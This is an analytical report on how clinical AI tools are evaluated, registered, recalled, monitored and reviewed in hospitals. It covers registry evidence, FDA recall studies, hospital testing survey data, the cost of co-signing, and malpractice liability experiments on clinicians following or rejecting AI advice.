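Researchers have twice counted how many AI radiology products in Europe lack peer-reviewed evidence, so it is possible to see a trend. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no such evidence for 64 of 100 products with the CE mark, the certification they need for sale in the EU. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the count with products listed on the Health AI Register in March 2023.

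| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products counted | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond technical performance and accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| New papers that went beyond technical performance and accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| New papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| New papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

Published evidence became much more common. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share that had it rose from 39% to 81%, but the kind of evidence hardly changed. The category "beyond technical performance and accuracy" is also broad, since it includes studies of whether radiologists read scans better with the software as well as studies of treatment, survival and cost.

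The register may have contributed a little to the improvement by embarrassing vendors whose pages listed no studies. But the products had also been on sale for longer, and European law had become stricter about clinical evidence. There is no group of unlisted products to compare them with.

Voluntary registers also have gaps. *How AI should be used in radiology* reports that researchers asked vendors on the same platform to submit or confirm a statement of each product's intended use, and got no reply for 46 of the 203 products. A statement of intended use is about the easiest thing a vendor can supply, and results that make the product look bad would presumably be harder to get.

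### Whether the results are accurate

A correct result can still mislead a buyer, as Epic's figures for its first sepsis model did. Developers produce much of the evidence themselves. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and 25 of the 34 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the trial would often find no results for people like them. A sponsored result may still be right, but a company decides which tests to run and has little reason to publish an unfavorable result.

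The evidence may also come from a different version of the tool. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) describe products that had different names in different countries, or were studied under one name and sold under another. Even after tracing a product's history, they found it hard to judge how far a study of an old version applied to the current one. They often had to ask manufacturers, many of whom didn't answer.

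### Whether hospitals read them and act

Ong and colleagues also examined the databases of 20 regulators, as they stood in May 2025. Most didn't mark which devices use AI. Very few published the clinical studies behind an approval, with the United States and Japan among the exceptions. Reports of harm typically sat in a separate database with different search terms. To find AI devices for eye images, the researchers had to start from products they already knew, follow the regulators' class codes to similar ones, search the medical literature and write to companies. A purchasing manager comparing two products is unlikely to do all that. (The authors' affiliations include Hardian Health, a company that is developing a combined database.)

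The difficulty of reading registry entries is fairly well documented, but less is known about what happens after someone reads one. None of the audits and recall studies discussed here measured whether a registry entry or a model card changed what a hospital bought, how clinicians used a tool, or how many patients were harmed.

According to Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed to abolish the American model card requirement. This fairly describes the evidence, but a lack of studies doesn't show that the cards don't work.

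Evidence on whether such information helps is limited and mixed. In the French mammography experiment, a summary of the AI tool's typical failures may have helped the second readers correct its errors. But more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model four years after the Michigan results came out, although many more had moved to the second version.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether registries make the tools in use safer. They would give some hospitals a registry entry with local results from similar hospitals before they choose a tool, give others only the vendor's usual material, and compare which tools the hospitals buy and how those tools perform a year later.

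### Missing validation and recalls

Recalls are the best available evidence on whether products with missing test results are worse. An FDA recall can be a software correction, a new warning, or removal from the market.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to the end of August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43.

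| Clinical performance study in public records | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

A hospital that refused every device without a reported study would have avoided 30 of the 43 recalled devices. It would also have turned down 368 devices that were not recalled, some of which may have been very good.

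The table makes the link between missing information and recalls look stronger than it is. After adjusting for other device features, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information raised the recall rate by 39%, but the 95% interval runs from a rate 16% lower to one about three and a half times as high. They accepted an 80% probability of a higher risk as sufficient evidence, which is a low standard. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one, and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

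Hardware seems to matter more. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can overheat or lose power no matter how well its AI was validated.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer association between recalls and a lack of reported validation. It linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). But the analysis did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, so hardware problems could explain part of the difference. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The two research teams also report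 different numbers of recalled devices, though their data end within three months of each other.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. That may be so, but large companies also have more units in use and may have more staff who look for faults. Recalls are generally a flawed measure of safety because they depend on somebody noticing a fault, so a bad tool that nobody monitors would have no recalls.

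Based on the recall studies, a buyer has reason to ask questions when a tool's registry entry lists no clinical study, but its absence doesn't show that the tool is dangerous.

### Incident reports that leave out the tool

Reports of harm could fill some gaps in the developers' results if the people who report an incident connect it to the right tool. Suppose the thyroid tool labels a cancer as benign, the endocrinologist agrees, and another hospital finds the cancer a year later. Whoever reports the incident calls it a "delayed diagnosis" and doesn't mention the software, so the tool's registry entry doesn't record the error.

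*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, explains why this is likely. Patients and relatives are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely see the AI tools used in their care. Clinicians may not know that a program uses AI, or may blame a colleague for an error that began with the software. A software update can also change a tool's risks without users realising.

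Duke Health has added a marker for AI to its ordinary system for reporting safety events:

1. A report can carry a flag showing that an AI tool may have been involved.
2. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, together with the people responsible for the tool.
3. The reviewer records how serious the event was, what caused it and how to prevent it, including cases where no harm occurred.
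4. Dashboards count the events by tool, place and severity, and serious ones go to senior leaders.

Joyce and colleagues also want every hospital to keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools, with a named person responsible for each. The inventory makes the flag more useful because an investigator can check which tools the patient's clinicians were using. But the flag still depends on someone suspecting the software. It would be safer if the patient's record automatically stored the name and version of every tool that contributed to a decision. The white paper gives no figures on how many events Duke's flag has caught. Nicoleta Economou, who co-wrote it, works in Duke Health's AI governance programme.

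National reporting is worse. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to the FDA's database of adverse events and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of them. The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product types in its table account for only 82%. The event location field was empty or uninformative in every report, and about a third had no date.

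The reports can also mislead. Both deaths in the sample turned out to be unrelated to the device, and one patient's false negative heart scan came from an analyst's mistake, not the software. Since the database doesn't record how often people use each device, a product may have many reports only because it is popular or because its maker is conscientious about reporting.

Ren and colleagues' data suggest how much such reports miss. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in the FDA database and no safety notice on the 18 European regulators' websites that the researchers searched, though some matches may have failed because product names differed. A hospital that relied on those sources would have found no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

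Better forms wouldn't solve all of this, because some faults only show up across many cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily an error, since one in five patients given that prediction should be healthy. But if the tool predicts 80% for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. A doctor who sees only one of those patients has nothing to report, so someone has to collect the predictions and outcomes for all 100.

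### A trial register and an implant register

Two older registries show how much a registry's usefulness depends on what people have to file. Of the two, ClinicalTrials.gov is more like a model card registry, because the organisation that runs a trial files the entry. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to post their results, usually within a year of finishing. Many sponsors posted them late or never, and for years the government fined nobody. Results had been posted for 12 of the 34 AI devices with a registered trial, though some of the other trials may not have been due to report.

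That register still did some good. When trials must be registered before they begin, outsiders can count the missing results and name the sponsors. A registry of finished AI tools doesn't allow this unless developers also register each test before they run it. Otherwise, a company could test a tool at five hospitals and publish only the best two results, and no one outside would know about the other three.

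Hospitals in Australia report each hip or knee replacement to a joint replacement registry, along with the exact implant and any later operation to replace it. These records showed that surgeons had to replace one metal hip, DePuy's ASR, unusually often. DePuy withdrew it in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010, after British registry data showed the same problem.

Individual surgeons could hardly have detected this. Suppose 12% of patients with a bad implant need another operation within five years, against 4% with a good one. A surgeon who has put in 25 of the bad ones would see about three failures instead of one, which could easily be bad luck. Among 2,500 registry patients with the bad implant, there would be about 300 instead of 100.

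The implant registry worked because hospitals supplied the data, so the manufacturer could not leave out bad results. It covered nearly all patients, including those who did well, which made it possible to calculate an implant's failure rate and compare it with the rates for other implants. The outcome it recorded also didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the product. But the process was slow, and surgeons had given the ASR to tens of thousands of people by the time it left the market.

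Clinical AI is harder to track than hip implants. Developers may update a tool several times a year, whereas an implant stays the same after the operation. Many AI errors also leave no sign as obvious as a second operation, and several tools and clinicians may contribute to one decision. A registry would suit tasks where a clear answer arrives later. For the thyroid tool, it could store the version and result for every scan, then check which patients appear in a cancer registry over the next few years.

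### Targeted testing after launch

A regulator more concerned with outcomes than paperwork could skip broad registration and instead test a few risky tools in use. Paragon Health Institute, an American policy institute, argues for this in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*. It says that testing before sale can't reveal faults that appear only later, that the FDA lacks the staff to monitor everything, and that extra costs would favour rich hospitals. It would limit the new checks to devices whose output is unpredictable and whose mistakes could do real harm, and leave the rest to existing safety rules.

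Paragon Health Institute proposes two kinds of check. Devices that adapt to new data would be retested at intervals using the manufacturer's original tests, with longer gaps for those that stay stable. Devices that are unpredictable by design, such as those built on language models, would be monitored for errors and safety events in ordinary use. Hospitals with the same device would pool summary results in a shared registry, without exchanging patient records or seeing the manufacturer's code.

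The argument about cost is strong because a model card for a program that reminds doctors about vaccines takes staff time and prevents very little harm. Like the implant registries, the proposal also gives the information to hospitals that see what happens to patients.

The Paragon Health Institute paper is weakest in how it chooses which devices get extra checks. It targets "unpredictable" devices, meaning those that can give different outputs for the same input. A fixed risk score would not get the extra checks, even if it were wrong for half the patients at a particular hospital. The paper cites Epic's sepsis model as an infamous failure, but in Michigan that model failed because it missed patients, not because it gave inconsistent outputs. Repeating the original tests could also overlook this kind of error. If a clinic's ultrasound machines are older than those in the manufacturer's data,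 the thyroid tool could pass every repeat test and keep missing cancers.

Lee and colleagues would put more of the burden on the manufacturer. They suggest that the FDA either require a prospective test before clearance or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The second option would be hard to ignore because a company that didn't supply the data would lose the right to sell. Under Paragon Health Institute's plan, manufacturers and hospitals take part voluntarily, so a company that wanted to hide poor results could stay out. The plan is also untried, and its next steps include finding partners for a pilot.

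Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and want trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance, with outcomes that matter to patients. Such trials would be far better than what exists now, but often still too small. A trial would need about 13,500 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends. Continuous records from many hospitals can cover enough patients more easily, but they are worse at showing whether the tool caused the difference.

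As a middle option, Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about important changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. These reports would at least indicate when old test results had stopped applying.

Targeted testing can't fully replace registration. A regulator needs a list of the tools in use before it can choose which ones to test. And if one hospital finds a serious fault in a tool, someone has to know which other hospitals are running the same version, or their patients will remain exposed to the fault.

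## What oversight costs, and how many hospitals do it

Co-signing takes a second clinician's time on every decision, so a hospital that makes twice as many decisions pays about twice as much for it. Validating a tool takes roughly the same work whether the hospital then uses it on 500 patients or 50,000, so it costs a small hospital more per patient than a large one.

### Hours per error

In the example hospital, a co-signer who spends three minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions needs 500 hours, or about a quarter of one doctor's working year. The benefit depends on how many of the 200 remaining errors the co-signer stops.

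| What the co-signer does, at three minutes per decision | Hours | Errors stopped | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything, catches 60% | 500 | 120 | 4.2 |
| Reviews everything, catches a third (like the second nurse in the 2026 trial) | 500 | 68 | 7.4 |
| Reviews everything, catches 20% | 500 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Reviews the riskiest 2,000, catches 60% | 100 | 72 | 1.4 |

Three minutes per decision is an assumption, though a plausible one. The primary care doctor who described receiving large numbers of test results each day spent two or three minutes on each notification, and clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a software-drafted note. At 4.5 minutes per decision, co-signing would take 750 hours and every figure in the last column would rise by half. Second checks also take substantial time in imaging, where the Swedish screening trial cut radiologists'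 reading workload by 44%, mostly by dropping second readings.

The first row is probably too optimistic, because it combines a quick look with a high catch rate. Suppose the co-signer catches 60% of the errors but needs ten minutes per scan to examine it, form an opinion and compare that opinion with the first clinician's. The work then takes about 1,670 hours, or 14 hours per error caught. The hurried co-signer who catches 20% spends slightly less time per error caught but misses 160 errors instead of 80. A hospital that compares schemes only by hours per error caught could therefore choose the worse one.

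If an hour of a doctor's time costs the hospital $200 (also an assumption), 4.2 to 12.5 hours costs about $830 to $2,500 per error. That is well worth paying to catch a missed cancer, but not to catch a repeat scan booked six months too early.

Reviewing only the riskiest decisions takes by far the least time of the options in the table. Even at ten minutes per decision, it would take 333 hours, or 4.6 hours per error. A hospital needs local validation to identify those decisions, so some of the money it spends on testing a tool would be recovered through shorter review lists.

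### Waiting, and good decisions reversed

The 500 hours don't include the time patients spend waiting. If each request takes an hour to answer, patients wait 10,000 hours in total, or 250 hours for each error that the weaker co-signer stops. An hour's delay makes no difference to a thyroid biopsy, but it could matter a great deal to a patient with sepsis who needs antibiotics. The Philadelphia trial of hard stops ended early because of four delayed treatments.

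Co-signers can also reverse some of the 9,800 decisions that are right after the first review. If all errors count equally, a co-signer who stops 40 errors does more harm than good if they reverse more than about 0.4% of those right decisions. For a co-signer who stops 120, the limit is about 1.2%. A reversal rate of 0.2% would add about 20 errors. The time spent per error prevented, after subtracting the added errors, would then double to about 25 hours for the weaker co-signer and rise to about five hours for the stronger one.

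In the French mammography experiment, second readers dismissed about 4% of the cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, but they also cleared many false alarms.

### What it takes to test a tool

Sanford Health runs 48 medical centres and more than 200 clinics in the American Midwest. According to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, a governance committee there vets each new AI product, and a data analytics team then validates it before anyone uses it on patients. David Newman, Sanford's chief medical officer for virtual care, called the process incredibly resource-intensive and said it still relied on outside studies. He thought smaller health systems could hardly sustain it.

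Hospitals also have many tools to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals with any AI used it for an average of 9.4 of 16 listed purposes. Suppose a hospital has ten tools and spends 200 staff hours a year (a guess, for illustration) testing and monitoring each one. The total is 2,000 hours, or about one full-time employee. That works out to six minutes per admission at a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, and four hours at one with 500.

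In late 2024 the Coalition for Health AI was planning a network of outside "assurance labs" to do some of this work. The labs would validate tools and check their performance over time, using data representative of a particular region's patients. The coalition's Brian Anderson told Axios that the labs should have no commercial ties to the vendors whose models they tested.

If vendors pay the labs, the labs depend on the companies they judge, much as auditors do. If each hospital pays for its own test, small hospitals are no better off than before. Hospitals as a whole would spend the least by paying for one good test and sharing the result. That is the best economic argument for a registry, although a shared test doesn't replace a local one.

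At present, the hospital usually pays for local testing, if anyone does. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons researchers have suggested for skipping it: the cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial reward, an underestimate of the possible harm, and a belief, often correct, that nobody requires it.

### Why small hospitals can't simply buy the answer

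Money would solve only part of a small hospital's problem, because the hospital also has too few patients. If a tool catches 80% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs about 96 patients with sepsis to measure that share to within about eight percentage points. If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year sees that many in five weeks. A hospital with 500 admissions a year needs nearly four years of records, and its patients, staff and record-keeping may all have changed in that time. Detecting a decline after launch is harder still, because the hospital can't use old records and must wait for new cases.

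Co-signing is also harder for small hospitals. The 10,000 decisions in the example come to about 27 a day, or roughly one an hour around the clock. A big hospital can spread these among the doctors on duty. A remote hospital with 25 beds may have only one doctor in the building at night, so the second clinician would have to co-sign from elsewhere, seeing the same screen as the first but unable to examine the patient.

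Small hospitals could pool their results, and those in a larger hospital group already can. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program may help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI. That money would probably improve safety more if several hospitals with similar patients used it to test the same tool together than if each hired a part-time analyst.

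### How many hospitals test their tools

The best figures on practice come from an annual American Hospital Association survey about hospitals' computer systems, answered by the person at each hospital who knows most about them. ONC published results for 2023 and 2024 in a data brief. In 2024, 2,253 nonfederal general hospitals responded, or 51% of those surveyed. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records. The survey asked those hospitals how many of their models had been evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system.

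| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models | Tested some or few | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | about 21% | 18% |

If the "don't know" answers are counted in the same total, as seems likely from the figures, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they did no testing. The larger problem is that the best-informed person at roughly one hospital in six couldn't say whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy, so it isn't clear who there would notice if a tool started to fail.

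News coverage of an earlier study was bleaker. Paige Nong and colleagues used the 2023 survey, which had 2,547 responses (a 58% response rate), for a January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*. Healthcare Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. MedTech Dive put the number of hospitals using such models at 1,696.

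That probably overstates the gap. According to ONC's brief, 44% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for bias in 2023, and another 29% tested some or a few. Nong's 44% therefore seems to count only the hospitals that tested all or most of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same cut-off for the 2024 survey, counting only hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their models.

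Between the two surveys, the share of hospitals that tested most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The increase in accuracy testing was limited to members of multi-hospital systems, where the share rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals it went from 44% to 41%.

| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Of those, tested most models for accuracy | For bias | Monitored most after launch | Share of all hospitals that use AI without having tested most of it for accuracy |
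|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% | 22% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% | 21% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% | 21% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% | 21% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% | 22% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% | 20% |

(The brief doesn't say which measure this breakdown uses, but the numbers fit the all-or-most shares. The last column is a rough calculation from the first two, and it includes hospitals that didn't know.)

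The last column shows that about a fifth of hospitals of every kind use predictive AI without knowing whether most of it works on their patients. Independent and remote hospitals test much less, but they also use much less AI, which is the main reason untested AI has so far been about as common there as elsewhere.

That protection is disappearing. In the 2025 survey, which 2,351 hospitals answered (a 55% response rate), Richwine and colleagues found that 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, but for generative AI the difference was about three points and could be due to chance. The most common use was software that writes notes from a recorded visit, at 73% of hospitals, while 34% used AI to draft discharge summaries. The paper doesn't cover whether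 hospitals tested these tools. A hospital can check a sepsis score against later diagnoses, but a discharge summary has no single right answer, so somebody has to compare it with the chart.

### What the survey answers can hide

A "yes" in these surveys may mean very little, because it could refer to a careful study of several thousand patients or a quick check in a spreadsheet. The question also covers models for billing and scheduling, where a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone.

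The wording makes it especially easy for hospitals in a group to report an evaluation, because data can come from "your hospital or health system". If a group of 40 hospitals tests a tool once, on patients at its main city hospital, all 40 can truthfully report that someone has evaluated it. For a rural hospital in the group, that test is closer to external validation than to local validation. Something like this may be happening among for-profit hospitals, of which 83% reported testing for accuracy, 83% testing for bias and 81% monitoring. The three rates would probably differ more if each hospital had answered separately, so perhaps a few large chains answered for all their members.

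In the autumn of 2024, Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he didn't know of one American health system that could do the validation AI needs. But in that year's survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested at least some of it for accuracy. These statements could both be true, because Califf was arguing for continual checks where clinicians use a tool, and a hospital can answer "yes" after testing one model once.

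Hospitals that build their own models or have high profit margins test more, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is consistent with a shortage of analysts being the main obstacle, because a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one.

### Twelve deployments with no reported oversight

A claim circulated in November 2026 that human oversight of clinical AI "vanishes the moment the software goes live". It comes from *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), written by a doctor who runs a health AI company, and is based on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in developing and testing the software, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing it after launch.

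The evidence as described doesn't support that conclusion. Yesil doesn't name the review, so a reader can't check how the 12 studies were chosen or what was counted as a formal mechanism. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, finding no formal mechanism in 12 studies would be compatible with up to about 22% of all such studies reporting one.

A paper can leave out oversight that exists. Researchers often write up a deployment soon after launch, when there is little monitoring to describe, and journals are more interested in whether the tool worked. The hospital may also run the monitoring, rather than the project team. A Duke-Margolis white paper describes a permanent programme at Duke Health that builds evaluation, oversight and monitoring into the running of its hospitals. A research team there could publish a study of one tool without mentioning that programme, and a reviewer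 would record no oversight.

Monitoring appears to be common, since 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said in the survey that they did at least some. That doesn't refute the review either, because a hospital can monitor a tool without involving clinicians, for example by having an analyst look at a dashboard every quarter. Many hospitals probably watch their software in some way, but far fewer give practising clinicians a regular part in it. Researchers could check this by asking a sample of hospitals for records of when they last tested each tool, who saw the results, and which tools they changed or withdrew because of them.

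Some published accounts describe continuing oversight. Scult and colleagues, who reported on Grow Therapy's AI coach, advise therapists to ask a company how often clinicians review conversations, how it selects those conversations, and what happens when a reviewer finds a problem. They regard the system as working if it changes in response to reviewers' findings, and think it would be impractical for clinicians to review every message.

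*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) shows that a hospital system may manage little central review even when it takes oversight seriously. The paper describes Scout, a language model tool that searches and summarises patient records. Clinicians can write reusable tasks for Scout, and it logs each use with the response, citations, cost and any feedback. Staff can then sample the answers, retest a task after the model changes, and find out who used a task that turns out to be faulty.

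Clinicians had run 752 of these tasks 15,322 times, and only two had completed central review for use across the whole organisation. If each review took one working day, checking all 752 would take one person about three years. The paper recommends letting clinicians write tasks freely, logging everything, and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it. This is a sensible use of limited time, although a task that only three doctors use can still harm their patients. The paper covers only the 29 days after the tool became available system-wide, so it can't show whether the sampling continues after the launch team moves to other work.

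### What physicians use and worry about

The American Medical Association's 2026 survey suggests that the amount of AI output needing review is growing quickly. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians now use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, for an average of 2.3 purposes each. The most common uses are summarising research and writing clinical documentation. More than three-quarters of physicians think AI helps them care for patients. The article gives no sample size or response rate, and physicians who like AI may have been more likely to respond.

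In the same survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about losing skills, and those in their first ten years of practice were more concerned. This doesn't show that physicians are losing skills, but if the concern proves justified, each mistake caught by co-signing will take more reviewing time as the years pass, because reviewers who have rarely made a diagnosis without AI will catch fewer of its mistakes in the same three minutes.

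Most physicians (85%) also want to be involved or consulted when their organisation adopts AI. A 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey, *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, suggests that many clinicians don't know the rules they already work under. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software, so it has an interest in the subject. Of the clinicians aware of any workplace AI policy, 35% knew of guidelines for validating the output. Only 22% said their organisation had a policy on which responsibilities belong to the clinician and which to the tool. Physicians in the AMA survey ranked a clear liability framework as their top regulatory priority.

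## Who is liable when a reviewed AI decision harms a patient

Most countries have no special liability rules for injuries from clinical AI. Courts apply the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, which is fairly clear for doctors but much less so for software.

### Negligence, hospitals and defective products

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that the clinician breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this structure as common to the United States and Germany. A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances, so a bad outcome alone doesn't prove a breach. Courts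 once defined that standard mainly by what other doctors customarily did. Many now ask what a competent doctor would have done with the knowledge and resources available.

In the United States, a jury usually decides liability after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges decide, and they rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert.

A hospital can be liable in two ways. Under vicarious liability, it is responsible for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many American doctors are contractors, which can let a hospital avoid this liability, though courts make exceptions. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing unsafe equipment, failing to maintain it, or setting a workload that makes careful work impossible. American states differ in how far they allow this second kind of claim.

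Product liability is a claim against the manufacturer. Its strict form requires the patient to prove a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings, but not carelessness. American courts disagree about whether stand-alone software is a product. Makers of drugs and devices benefit from the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a maker that properly warns the doctor generally doesn't have to warn the patient. Nobody knows how well that rule will fit software whose faults the doctor can't see.

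The Supreme Court has allowed patients to bring many state-law claims over devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, which most AI devices take. It has blocked most such claims over devices that went through the stricter premarket approval process.

Applied to reviewed AI decisions, this law leaves some points settled and others to prediction:

| Case | Settled | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
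| The clinician follows wrong advice | "The software told me to" is no defence by itself | Whether following a well-tested tool will count as reasonable when its advice departs from usual care |
| The clinician rejects right advice | The patient must show that the rejection was unreasonable and that it caused harm | Whether competent practice will come to include using AI |
| A second clinician co-signs an error | The first clinician remains liable | How much a co-signer has to check |
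| A registry entry warned of the fault | A warning the hospital received is evidence that it knew | Whether a hospital has to look for warnings |

### Following or rejecting the advice

In the earlier example, the endocrinologist accepts the thyroid tool's "benign" rating and another hospital finds the cancer a year later. The endocrinologist is liable if a competent colleague would have recognised the danger on the same scan and the patient can prove that the delay did harm. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, so the patient may have little to claim if the delay changed neither the operation needed nor the prognosis. The need to prove harm also protects an endocrinologist who dismisses a correct warning.

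Experiments on automation bias could make it harder to judge what a competent colleague would do. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that ordinary radiologists follow the tool. This argument might succeed in a court that measures care by custom, but it might fail if the court asks what a reasonable doctor should do.

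In 2019, Nicholson Price and other legal scholars predicted that doctors would be discouraged from following unusual AI advice because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction on potential jurors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Each participant read about a physician treating ovarian cancer using an approved AI tool that was routine at the hospital. The tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the physician either followed or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score suggests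 a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' answers matter because German courts take their experts from the profession.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
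| Standard | Five times the dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Five times the standard | Five times the dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Five times the standard | Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the physician gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Price's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about following AI. A physician who gave the standard dose against the tool's advice did slightly worse than one who gave five times as much on its recommendation.

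Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the pattern is indeed the same. But the AI's support was worth only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of its value three years earlier. Perhaps people had become less impressed by AI. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the American participants in the second study, against about a third in the first, so the two groups may not be fully comparable. (Tobia and colleagues found that their results held when they put the excluded participants back.)

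These ratings are very different from jury verdicts. Participants didn't hear expert witnesses or deliberate with 11 other jurors, and the experiment used only one scenario. Most successful malpractice claims also end in settlements, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University asked mock jurors more directly whether a radiologist was liable for a missed diagnosis. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI tool had read the same scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. The figures below are the shares of participants who judged the radiologist liable. The "about 33%" comes from Brown University's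 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and the rest come from AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

| | Brain bleed | Brain bleed, error rate given | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | about 33% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 48.8% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the software correctly flagged the abnormality, the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist rose by 23 percentage points in the bleed case and 15 points in the cancer case. Telling jurors that half of the software's flags were false alarms eliminated the increase in the bleed case.

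Together, the experiments suggest that disagreeing with AI is legally risky, at least when the patient is harmed. A clinician who responds to that risk by agreeing with AI more often will accept more false alarms and more false reassurances. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a similar worry about incentives that push radiologists to agree with the software. Liability could reinforce the automation bias that review is supposed to counter.

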